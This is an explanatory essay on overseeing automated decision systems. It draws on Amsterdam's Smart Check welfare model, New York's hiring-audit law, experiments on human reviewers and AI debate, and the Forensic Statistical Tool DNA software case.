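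Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that averages for large groups could also hide unequal treatment of smaller groups within them. Suppose a model wrongly flags 5% of Dutch men, 15% of Dutch women, 15% of migrant men and 5% of migrant women. If the four groups are equally large, the rate is 10% for men, for women, for Dutch applicants and for migrants. A scorecard with a row for each of those would show no difference, although Dutch women are three times as likely as migrant women to be wrongly flagged. Adding rows for combinations helps, but each row soon covers too few people to give a reliable rate.

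The city then tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications over several months in the spring and summer of 2023. The model was meant to send fewer people to investigators, but it sent more, and it was hardly any better than caseworkers at picking out applications that deserved investigation. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

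The city's own summary, on its research site openresearch.amsterdam, is more favorable. It describes the model as apparently better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and calls the bias analysis inconclusive. The performance claim is hard to reconcile with the journalists' account, which deserves more weight because Lighthouse Reports had the counts behind its figures and the summary does not give them. Lighthouse Reports also says the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had no human results from the same months for comparison. The Pulitzer Center article, however, describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model.

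Both accounts of bias may be right. If half of the 1,600 applications came from women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men (80 people), a rate 22% higher for women would mean about 98 women wrongly flagged. Even if the model treated men and women alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in six. The real proportions may have been different, but a pilot of this size could easily produce a worrying gap without proving that the model caused it.

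### How the pilot came to an end

The earliest objections came from the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. City staff presented the project to it in late 2021, explaining the inputs, the bias analysis and the effect on caseworkers' routines. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It argued that treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory, and that there was too little democratic control over the city's use of algorithms on residents' data. Only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so it also considered running everyone's data through a model disproportionate.

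The city removed age and some other inputs but carried on. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte were more favourable than the council, and all approved the project. The council turned out to be right, but this is weak evidence that laypeople saw what the experts missed, because Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would have accepted any version of Smart Check. If he was right, it would have objected to a sound model too. Its advice is better evidence that people with no technical training, given a clear presentation, could find an input they considered unfair and get the city to remove it.

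De Zwart recommended ending the project in early November 2023. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs (a member of the city's executive), told the city council he had decided to stop it. He had required the team to prevent unintended discrimination with certainty, and the team could not show that it had done so. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot in which the algorithm proved heavily biased. A council committee received the final evaluation the following February. Two parties, GroenLinks and D66, asked for a technical session, where staff explained the model and the difficulty of measuring bias. On 17 April the council members agreed with the alderman's decision.

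These politicians didn't need to read code, because the results showed that investigations had gone up, that the model was barely more accurate than the people it replaced, and that its errors fell unevenly. They could also decide who had the burden of proof. Groot Wassink expected the team to rule out discrimination, so an inconclusive result was enough to end the project. If he had expected critics to prove discrimination, the project could have continued.

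Technical staff had to work out what had gone wrong. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold of 0.56 was too low, probably because cases worth investigating were much more common in the training data than among real applicants. Raising the threshold would have been easy, but nobody has fully explained why the bias changed direction. De Koning's team wanted about another 12 months to test and refine the model. The alderman could refuse without knowing the cause, but to judge whether 12 months would be enough, he would have had to ask someone who understood the model.

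The journalists' experience also shows that an outsider may learn little from code alone. They had the city's code and technical documents but could not check its findings without data about real applicants, which privacy law barred the city from sharing. Instead, they designed their own tests, and the city ran them and returned totals for each group. The journalists acknowledge that the city could have given them false numbers, though they saw no sign of it. They also found that the city could not recreate its original split of the data into training and test cases, and that some results differed from its published bias report by more than rounding could explain. The conclusions were substantially the same, but a politician reading that report would not have known that the city could not reproduce it exactly.

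The project cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. After it stopped, caseworkers took over the first screening again, and by the city's own measurements they were biased too. The city has promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but has postponed it several times. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called the outcome "a bit like no decision". Councillors had a scorecard for the model and could demand improvement, but have no regular one for the caseworkers.

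The city's public Algorithm Register entry, last edited in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still describes it as fairer than the existing process and better than staff at choosing cases. That description reflects hopes from before the pilot, and the entry doesn't include the pilot's results.

### New York's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, applies to employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion. They must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, and they must publish the results and tell candidates about the tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city can fine employers that don't comply.

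The main score is the *impact ratio*. An auditor works out each group's *selection rate*, the share of its applicants whom the tool selects, and divides it by the highest group's rate. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 400 men and 90 of 300 women. The men's rate is 50% and the women's is 30%, so the women's impact ratio is 30/50, or 0.6. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The city's rules require ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them, which partly addresses the objection de Zwart raised in Amsterdam.

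The impact ratio is a version of statistical parity, so it shows whether groups are selected at equal rates but not whether the tool's decisions are correct. A tool that picked applicants at random would have ratios close to 1. For Amsterdam's original model, if not being flagged counts as being selected, the selection rates were 47.0% for non-Dutch applicants and 65.4% for Dutch ones, giving an impact ratio of 0.72. This ratio reflects the gap in flags but does not show that flags against Dutch applicants were more often wrong.

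The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If a tool selects 98% of men and 96% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.98, which is close to parity. The same tool rejects 2% of men and 4% of women, so women are twice as likely to be rejected.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer whose audit gives a ratio of 0.6 can post the result and keep using the tool. However, federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, and rejected applicants can sue under other laws. This creates awkward incentives, because publishing a poor score exposes an employer to lawsuits, but Local Law 144 doesn't require the employer to improve the tool.

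An employer can often avoid publishing scores by deciding that the law doesn't cover its software. The law's definition starts with any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling or data analytics, as quoted in RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), but it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that condition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other evidence. A company whose recruiters also read CVs may conclude that its tool falls outside the law, and it doesn't have to tell anyone that it considered the question.

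For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because some may have used no automated tool and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether a company has nothing to publish or is ignoring the law, and the paper is named after this problem.

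The city's enforcement agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, had much the same difficulty. In December 2025, the State Comptroller, New York's chief public auditor, published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to RiskTemplate, the department had found one instance of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential instances that it had missed. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's complaint handling and the accuracy of its compliance reviews.

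Those 17 cases were potential violations, and 32 companies are too few for a reliable citywide rate. The comparison still reflects badly on the department, because the Comptroller's staff were looking for missing audits and notices, which they could do without access to code. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Applicants to those employers often don't know that software has screened them, so they have no reason to complain.

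The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the department promised to adopt most of them. In August, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still singled out the enforcement gaps in a legal briefing for employers. Illinois takes a different approach, according to the same briefing. Amendments to the state's human rights law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, require employers to give notice when they use AI and prohibit using it in a discriminatory way, so a bad result can itself be evidence of a violation. New York City's government also relies on self-reporting for its own software, with agencies disclosing which AI tools they use, according to City & State's (2026) coverage of a later audit by the Comptroller.

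A pass mark would give New York's regulator something to enforce. If the law barred tools with a ratio below 0.8, the employer in the example would have to improve its tool or stop using it. But employers would have good reason to adjust their tools only until they reached 0.8, the kind of distortion Nguyen found in arts funding and law schools. They could reach it without making better choices, for instance by selecting more women at random. A pass mark also would not affect employers that had decided the law did not cover them. The city would first need to find out which employers use these tools, perhaps by making every large employer file a statement even if it has no audit to publish.

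Amsterdam's officials had none of these problems. They knew the system existed because they were paying for it, they had set conditions for it in advance, and one of them could switch it off. Their score also drew on investigators' findings about individual applicants, so it included evidence of mistakes as well as unequal treatment. A government can arrange these advantages more easily for a system it builds itself than for software used by thousands of private companies.

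### How much a clean score proves

Suppose a vendor tests its software on 300 cases and reports no failures. The software could still fail on other cases, and a director can use a simple calculation to estimate how high the failure rate might be.

Let *p* be the chance that the software fails in any one case. If the tests are independent, the chance that it passes all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high failure rate would make a perfect result unlikely, so one can ask how high *p* could be before the chance of a perfect result fell to 5%:

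(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this value the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. With 300 tests and no failures, it is 3/300, or 1%. Software that fails 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests, so the result does not rule that rate out at the usual standard. At that rate, a system that makes a million decisions a year would fail 10,000 times.

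The bound falls slowly, taking 3,000 clean tests to reach 0.1% and about three million to reach one failure in a million. A single failure in 300 tests raises it from 1% to about 1.6%. No number of tests will bring it to zero, so testing can't provide the certainty Groot Wassink asked for. Taken literally, his condition would have ruled out the caseworkers as well as every possible model. A leader can set a condition that testing can meet by naming the highest failure rate she would accept. If that rate is one in 1,000, she needs at least 3,000 clean tests.

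The same arithmetic applies separately to each group. If only 30 of the 300 test cases involved applicants over 60, finding no failures is still consistent with a failure rate of about 10% for that group. A reassuring overall average can therefore provide almost no evidence about the people most at risk.

The calculation also assumes that the vendor reported every test it ran. Software that fails 1% of the time will pass every test in about one of every 20 batches of 300. A vendor that ran 14 batches would have a slightly better than even chance of getting at least one batch with no failures, and could report only that one. A director should ask how many tests the vendor ran in total, including on earlier versions, and whether it chose the number in advance. The calculation further assumes that the tests are independent. Three hundred slightly altered copies of one CV may all pass for the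 same reason, in which case they provide little more evidence than one test.

Above all, the test cases must resemble the cases the system will handle in use. The formula gives the failure rate only for the kind of case the tester drew. The best protection is to draw cases at random from real use and compare the results with an independent record, as election auditors do with paper ballots. Smart Check's reweighted model looked fair on a year of real applications from Amsterdam, a more realistic test than most vendors offer. But when the city used it on new applicants in 2023, the model was biased again, this time in the opposite direction.

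## Named reviewers: experiments on people who check automated decisions

Test scores summarise a system's results across many decisions, so many organisations also have someone check its decisions one at a time. In Amsterdam, for example, three employees were supposed to handle each application that Smart Check flagged. A *named reviewer* is an identified person who must check or approve a system or its decisions and is accountable for doing so. Naming a reviewer gives a leader someone to question when things go wrong. But the reviewer can prevent harm only if they can tell a wrong output from a right one, and in experiments people have often been poor at this.

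### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 experiment by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, in which people in a simulated cockpit followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when the automation was present.

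Reviewers can also reject advice that is better than their own judgement, a tendency researchers call *algorithm aversion*. In a policy brief for ZEW, a German economic research institute, Walter (2023) reports that judges commonly overrule algorithmic recommendations in ways that harm defendants. He cites a study by Stevenson and Doleac, which found that judges would have jailed considerably fewer people, with no loss of public safety, if they had followed the recommendations.

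Telling reviewers to be more sceptical may lead them to accept fewer wrong answers from an AI but reject more correct ones. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error. It combined ten datasets containing over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. The AI was right in 77% of cases. People had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but not much. When the AI contradicted their first judgement, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong.

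The paper's estimates imply that seeing the advice raised people's accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 points when it was wrong. People gained overall only because the AI was usually right. A reviewer whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes would therefore have done better on the cases it got wrong if she had not seen its answer.

An earlier meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, but when the AI was more accurate, adding a person tended to make the results worse than the AI's alone. An agency that bought software because it was more accurate than its staff could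 therefore get worse decisions by having those staff check it. A reviewer may still be worth the extra errors if she reliably stops the few that would ruin someone's life, but these averages don't measure that.

### Recruiters and lenders with a biased adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct an AI that discriminated (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each spent five minutes adding up numbers. Each also received a loan, which tripled in value, and chose how much to repay. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well at the sums and who would repay generously. The "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview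 score. The "generic" version added gender and nationality, and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third worked alone, a third had advice from the fair AI and a third from the generic one. The researchers told those with AI advice which kind they had, and warned those with the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. That warning was clearer than most reviewers in real organisations get. The screen also showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade.

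Human review did not protect the applicants from discrimination. Professionals working alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but the bias by nationality remained. With the generic AI, which was discriminatory, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one.

They didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that this was algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. But the discriminatory advice changed who got chosen. A reviewer may often overrule an AI and still pass on its bias, because a slight push in the same direction across thousands of decisions is enough to disadvantage a group.

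Pay may have made matters worse, because the professionals earned more if their chosen applicant performed well, and most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, even the discriminatory one. In later interviews with 13 volunteers, participants said they represented their employer's perspective and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer instructions on when to override the AI. Real recruiters may behave differently, since the experiment described applicants by only six characteristics and offered participants only a small payment, but they also answer to employers.

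Participants in a University of Washington experiment agreed much more closely with biased advice. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, they chose three of five candidates to interview, first without advice and then with suggestions that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Four candidates were equally qualified, and names and affiliations signalled their race. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 528 participants favoured the same group as the AI up to 90% of the time. The AI may have influenced them more than it did the European professionals because the equal credentials left them little else to go on, while the professionals could weigh education, income and interview scores.

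### What makes a reviewer better

People can learn to distrust a bad adviser if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss science and logic questions with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The researchers then measured how often it persuaded people in a fifth conversation.

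When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded 67% of them, and one that had always been wrong persuaded 21%. Without the correct answers, the figures were 38% and 48%. The paper treats the two assistants as equally persuasive in this case, so participants had not learned to doubt an assistant that was wrong in all four conversations.

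This is Goldman's point about track records, and it is a problem for many reviewers because they get little feedback. A recruiter, for example, rarely learns how a rejected candidate would have performed. An organisation can supply some of this feedback by fully investigating a random sample of cases, including ones the reviewer approved, and telling her the results.

Explanations have helped reviewers less than one might expect. Walter cites an experiment in which a simple explanation of a biased algorithm helped more participants identify the bias. But a reviewer who notices a general bias still doesn't know which decisions it distorted, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre study knew about the bias from the start. In Berger and colleagues' data, expert dermatologists were no more accurate when the advice came with an explanation.

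Skill at the task matters more. In the five datasets where the same people worked with and without advice, those who were most accurate alone were also the most accurate with an AI. But using AI may erode that skill. Gaube and colleagues list reduced practice and missing feedback among the causes. They cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of experienced doctors at Polish clinics. After the clinics introduced AI to help find precancerous growths, the doctors' detection rate in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study compared two periods rather than randomly assigning doctors to use AI, so something else may have contributed to the fall.

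A skilled reviewer also needs time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they checked less when they were short of time or thought the stakes were low, sometimes without noticing. More accurate software can make attention harder to sustain. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) points out that people may feel useless when a highly accurate system leaves them little to contribute.

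#### Keeping the first judgement independent

One common remedy is to make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Berger and colleagues evaluated a stricter version, in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and, if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. Using existing data, they calculated that this would have been more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. It would have needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

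The gain hides a trade-off. In 1,000 typical cases, the AI would rightly disagree with the first person in about 210 and wrongly disagree in about 130. The paper's percentages give these results:

| | Correct AI answers adopted (of 210) | Wrong AI answers rejected (of 130) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person who sees the AI's advice | 71 | 104 | 175 |
| Second person breaks the tie | 149 | 61 | 210 |

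The tiebreaker gets 35 more cases right, but lets through 43 more of the AI's mistakes. A hospital that wants as many correct diagnoses as possible should prefer it, but a benefits agency mainly worried about wrongly cutting off someone's income might not. In roughly 100 other cases, the AI and the first person make the same mistake, and neither method catches it.

#### Testing the reviewer

A leader can't judge a reviewer by how often she agrees with the system. Suppose the system gets 1% of decisions wrong and she checks 200 a day. A perfect reviewer would overrule two and approve 99%, while one who never read the files would approve 100%. To tell them apart, the organisation can mix cases it knows are wrong into her normal work. If she catches 30 out of 60, she is probably missing about half of all such errors. Even if she catches all 60, the 3/*n* rule means she could still be missing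 up to 5% of them.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) treats the quality of oversight as something to measure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends including cases with known errors in the reviewer's training, and auditing a sample of the cases where she agreed with the system to check for rubber-stamping. It adds that overriding the system must not damage her career, for instance by making her miss a target for completed cases. A manager without technical training can arrange all of this, provided somebody can establish the right answers.

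### When the reviewer is a programmer

Supporters of technical gatekeeping might argue that these reviewers failed because they could not inspect the systems. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 software developers who had that ability. They used *agents*, AI systems that plan and carry out programming tasks with some independence. Most had at least seven years' experience, and 12 worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers.

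The developers put considerable effort into instructing the agents and agreeing plans with them, but rarely watched them work. Afterwards, some read every line of the code. Many took shortcuts:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They treated code that passed its tests as correct.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. One developer released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier.

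Some developers also gained confidence when two agents gave similar answers, although agents that share a weakness may make the same mistake. Review was difficult partly because agents produced a lot of code, which developers found harder to understand than their own. A small correction could mean reviewing everything again.

Under time pressure, expert programmers relied on plans and test results, which are much like the summaries and scorecards a non-technical leader uses. They still had an advantage, because they could open the code when a test failed and judge whether the tests were any good. The interviews, held in July and August 2025, relied on developers' accounts of their own work. They don't show how many faults the shortcuts let through, or whether developers who read every line caught more.

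The lesson for leaders is to find out what a technical review involved, because "an engineer approved it" could mean that she spent a week tracing how the program handles unusual claims or that she glanced at a list of passed tests.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Many laws require a human to supervise automated decisions. Ben Green, who studies technology policy, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies also do harm, because an agency can defend a flawed or controversial system by pointing to the human who checks it. The officials and vendors who chose the system escape responsibility, while front-line staff are given a job they can't perform.

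Green wants agencies to justify a system before they use it. An agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. It could go ahead only if the public and its representatives reviewed and approved that justification. An agency that couldn't show its reviewers catch errors could not rely on them to make the system acceptable.

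Robodebt supports part of this argument. A serious demand for evidence before launch might have revealed the 2014 comparison of averaged debts with manual ones. But Robodebt also shows that human checking can be valuable. Before it removed their checks, compliance officers could get independent evidence from employers. Most participants in the experiments had no such evidence. Green's doubts apply most strongly to reviewers who see only the system's output and the data behind it.

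Green's alternative also depends on honest evidence. An agency that hid legal advice from its own Cabinet could also make its reviewers look good by testing them on easy cases with plenty of time. Someone outside the agency would need to choose the cases or repeat the test. Democratic review would also be slow, and it would be impractical for a city to vote on every spreadsheet that ranks applications. His procedure makes more sense for systems that can take away someone's income or freedom.

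### Blame and incentives

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that a human operator, such as a reviewer, who has responsibility but little control can absorb the blame for a failure. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel suggested it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators made serious mistakes, partly because their instruments misled them, and took much of the blame. A welfare officer who approves a wrong decision because her screen omits half the file could end up in a similar position.

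Defenders of named responsibility reply that its main purpose is to change what people do before anything goes wrong. Someone who expects to answer for a decision has a reason to ask awkward questions and to refuse to sign. Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants in a simulated flight task that they would have to justify their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias, but accountability for other parts of the task did not have the same benefit. An organisation that holds reviewers accountable mainly for speed should therefore not expect them to check more carefully.

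These participants could check the automation against other instruments, so accountability gave them a reason to use information they already had. It can't do that for a reviewer who has no such information.

#### The Senior Managers Regime

Britain has held senior managers of banks individually responsible for their areas since March 2016, under the Senior Managers Regime introduced after the financial crisis. Each manager has a written statement of what she is responsible for. If the bank breaks a regulatory rule in her area, the regulator can penalise her, but it must show that she did not take the steps that someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take.

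Regulators have used the regime in a case about software. In April 2018, TSB, a British bank, moved its customers' records to a new computer platform, and many of its 5.2 million customers had trouble using their accounts. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined the former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed its main IT supplier properly, and that TSB had not obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready. Regulators had already fined TSB £48.65 million.

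The regulator faulted Abarca for failing to demand proper evidence from a supplier, not for missing a bug. He had a technical job, but a non-technical executive can also demand such evidence. He had authority over the arrangements with the supplier, and the bank paid a much larger penalty than he did, so he was not simply taking the blame for a failure outside his control.

It is harder to establish whether the regime prevents failures. In the regulator's own 2020 evaluation, a large majority of surveyed firms said the regime had improved behaviour, but firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator that. The rules also covered all banks at once and followed many other reforms, so there is no good comparison group. Abarca held a post covered by the regime when TSB's migration failed, so personal responsibility doesn't prevent every failure.

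### Hearing two advisers instead of one

The reviewers in the experiments so far had one adviser and had to decide whether to believe it. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less knowledgeable judge picks the winner. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI argues for an answer the experimenters assign, which is wrong about half the time.

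The first results were discouraging. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) gave people one argument for each of two answers. A quarter of the participants mistrusted the arguments, and the paper suggested that debaters might need to respond to each other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, but people still did about as well without any arguments.

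Later experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and Rein, 2023), human debaters had read a passage that the judge had not, and could reveal short quotations from it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), AI debaters argued about science-fiction stories. A tool marked each quotation that appeared in the story, and judges were told to trust only the marked quotations. Human judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

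Two newer studies used questions on which people may start with mistaken beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues ran experiments with a total of 507 people, asking them about little-known scientific and technological developments.

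| Study | Accuracy with one adviser | Accuracy with two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% before, 60.0% after | 63.2% before, 70.1% after |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% before, 48.8% after | 41.3% before, 57.6% after |

Debate did better in all four, but the benefit varied. In Rahman and colleagues' study, people with mainstream views were right 71.1% of the time after a debate and about 56% after hearing one adviser. For sceptics the figures were 69.0% and 64.3%, a gap small enough that it could be due to chance. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate corrected many mistaken beliefs, but people scored only 57.6%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

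The comparison also flatters debate, because few organisations would keep an adviser who was wrong half the time. Rahman and colleagues' detailed results make it possible to see how much this matters. People who heard one adviser were right about 84% of the time when the adviser was right, and about 37% when it was wrong. If an adviser is right with probability *q*, a person's expected accuracy is

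0.84*q* + 0.37(1 − *q*).

When *q* is about 0.7, this equals the 70% that people achieved with debate. If people reacted the same way to a more reliable adviser, a leader whose adviser was right more than about 70% of the time would do better to hear that adviser alone. Debate is therefore most useful when she has good reason to doubt her adviser or cannot tell how reliable it is.

Debate may also offer some protection against a persuasive adviser. When Khan and colleagues selected more persuasive arguments, AI judges became less accurate with a single adviser but more accurate with a debate. Human judges might respond differently.

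A board has to combine several people's judgements. Carro and colleagues found that groups did best when members voted separately after the debate and the researchers gave confident votes more weight. This raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate before giving their final answers did not improve the results. Directors might therefore write down their views before the chair opens the discussion.

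*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested AI judges on programming and logic problems and found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of taking them on trust. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, because a single independent critique provided most of the benefit. If the same holds for people, a minister may need only one capable critic of a proposal and a way to check that critic's claims.

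That critic needs access to the system. In the more successful reading experiments, the debaters had the whole text and could quote it against each other. A critic who has seen only the vendor's brochure has no comparable evidence to quote. Courts face the same problem when they hear opposing experts on software.

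## Software in court: New York's DNA program and the Post Office's Horizon system

Judges who have never written a program sometimes have to decide whether to trust one. Unlike the lay judges in the debate experiments, they can order a party to hand over evidence. In New York, a judge ordered a crime laboratory to disclose the source code of its DNA software, and an expert who read it found an undisclosed function. In London, a judge found serious faults in the Post Office's accounting system after studying its maker's error records and hearing witnesses cross-examined. Courts had already relied on both systems for years.

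### A program for mixed DNA

A gun that several people have handled may carry a little DNA from each. The Office of Chief Medical Examiner, which runs New York City's crime laboratory, wrote the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) to interpret such mixtures. The investigative newsroom ProPublica reports that the laboratory used it in about 1,350 criminal cases from 2011 to 2017 and successfully opposed defence lawyers' requests to see the code.

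Laboratories at the time compared DNA at about 15 places on the genome. At each place a person has two copies, one from each parent, and the copies come in several versions. A mixture might show four or five versions at one place. If the sample is tiny, the test can miss versions that are present or pick up stray ones. FST allowed for both errors and calculated a *likelihood ratio*, which for a two-person mixture is

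P(test result | the suspect and one unknown person left the DNA) / P(test result | two unknown people left the DNA).

The program worked out this ratio at each place and multiplied the ratios. A product of 1,000 means that the test result is 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed DNA than if he didn't. It doesn't mean that the odds are 1,000 to 1 that he did. If the other evidence puts the odds at 1 to 10,000, the DNA raises them only to 1 to 10.

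FST's developers described their validation study in a 2012 journal article. They used over 2,000 test runs to estimate how often versions go missing, then tried the program on 454 samples whose contributors they knew. For each sample, they calculated ratios for the true contributors and for more than 1,200 people who had not contributed. The second group produced over half a million comparisons. New York State's Commission on Forensic Science had approved the program in December 2010.

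### What the expert found in the code

In July 2016, Judge Valerie Caproni ruled in *United States v. Johnson* that the source code was relevant to a hearing on whether a jury should hear the DNA evidence, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*. She ordered the laboratory to show the code to the defence under a protective order that barred the defence from sharing it. *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System* reports that Nathan Adams, a systems engineer who read the code, found a function that discarded data in some circumstances, contrary to the method the laboratory had described in testimony, in scientific papers and at conferences.

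The function dropped a place from the calculation if the versions found there together made up at least 97% of the copies in any population group the program used. When the versions in a mixture account for 97% of copies, about 94% of people (0.97 × 0.97) carry only those versions, so a match is weak evidence against a suspect. But if he is one of the other 6%, the mismatch is good evidence in his favour, and the function discarded it.

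Suppose the other 14 places give a combined ratio of 1,000, and the fifteenth, where the suspect doesn't match, gives 0.05. The correct overall ratio is 1,000 × 0.05, or 50. If the program drops the fifteenth place, it reports 1,000, which makes the evidence look 20 times stronger than it is.

The laboratory added the function in 2011, after the validation study and the commission's approval. In *The Right to Confront Your Accusers* (2019), Jeanna Matthews and colleagues measured its effect on the laboratory's own validation samples. The function dropped data in 104 of 439 samples, or 23.7%, and tended to make non-contributors look more like contributors. Adams co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an independent check of his work. But other researchers can repeat the test, because Caproni lifted the protective order in October 2017 and ProPublica put the code online (ProPublica, *Federal Judge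 Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*).

The laboratory stood by FST, though it had already replaced the program with STRmix, a more widely used commercial one. The Johnson case ended before Caproni had to decide whether FST was reliable. A former member of the state commission testified that he had been wrong to approve the laboratory's techniques for difficult samples, according to Pacific Standard's *Negligent DNA Testing Has Affected Thousands of New York Criminal Cases*.

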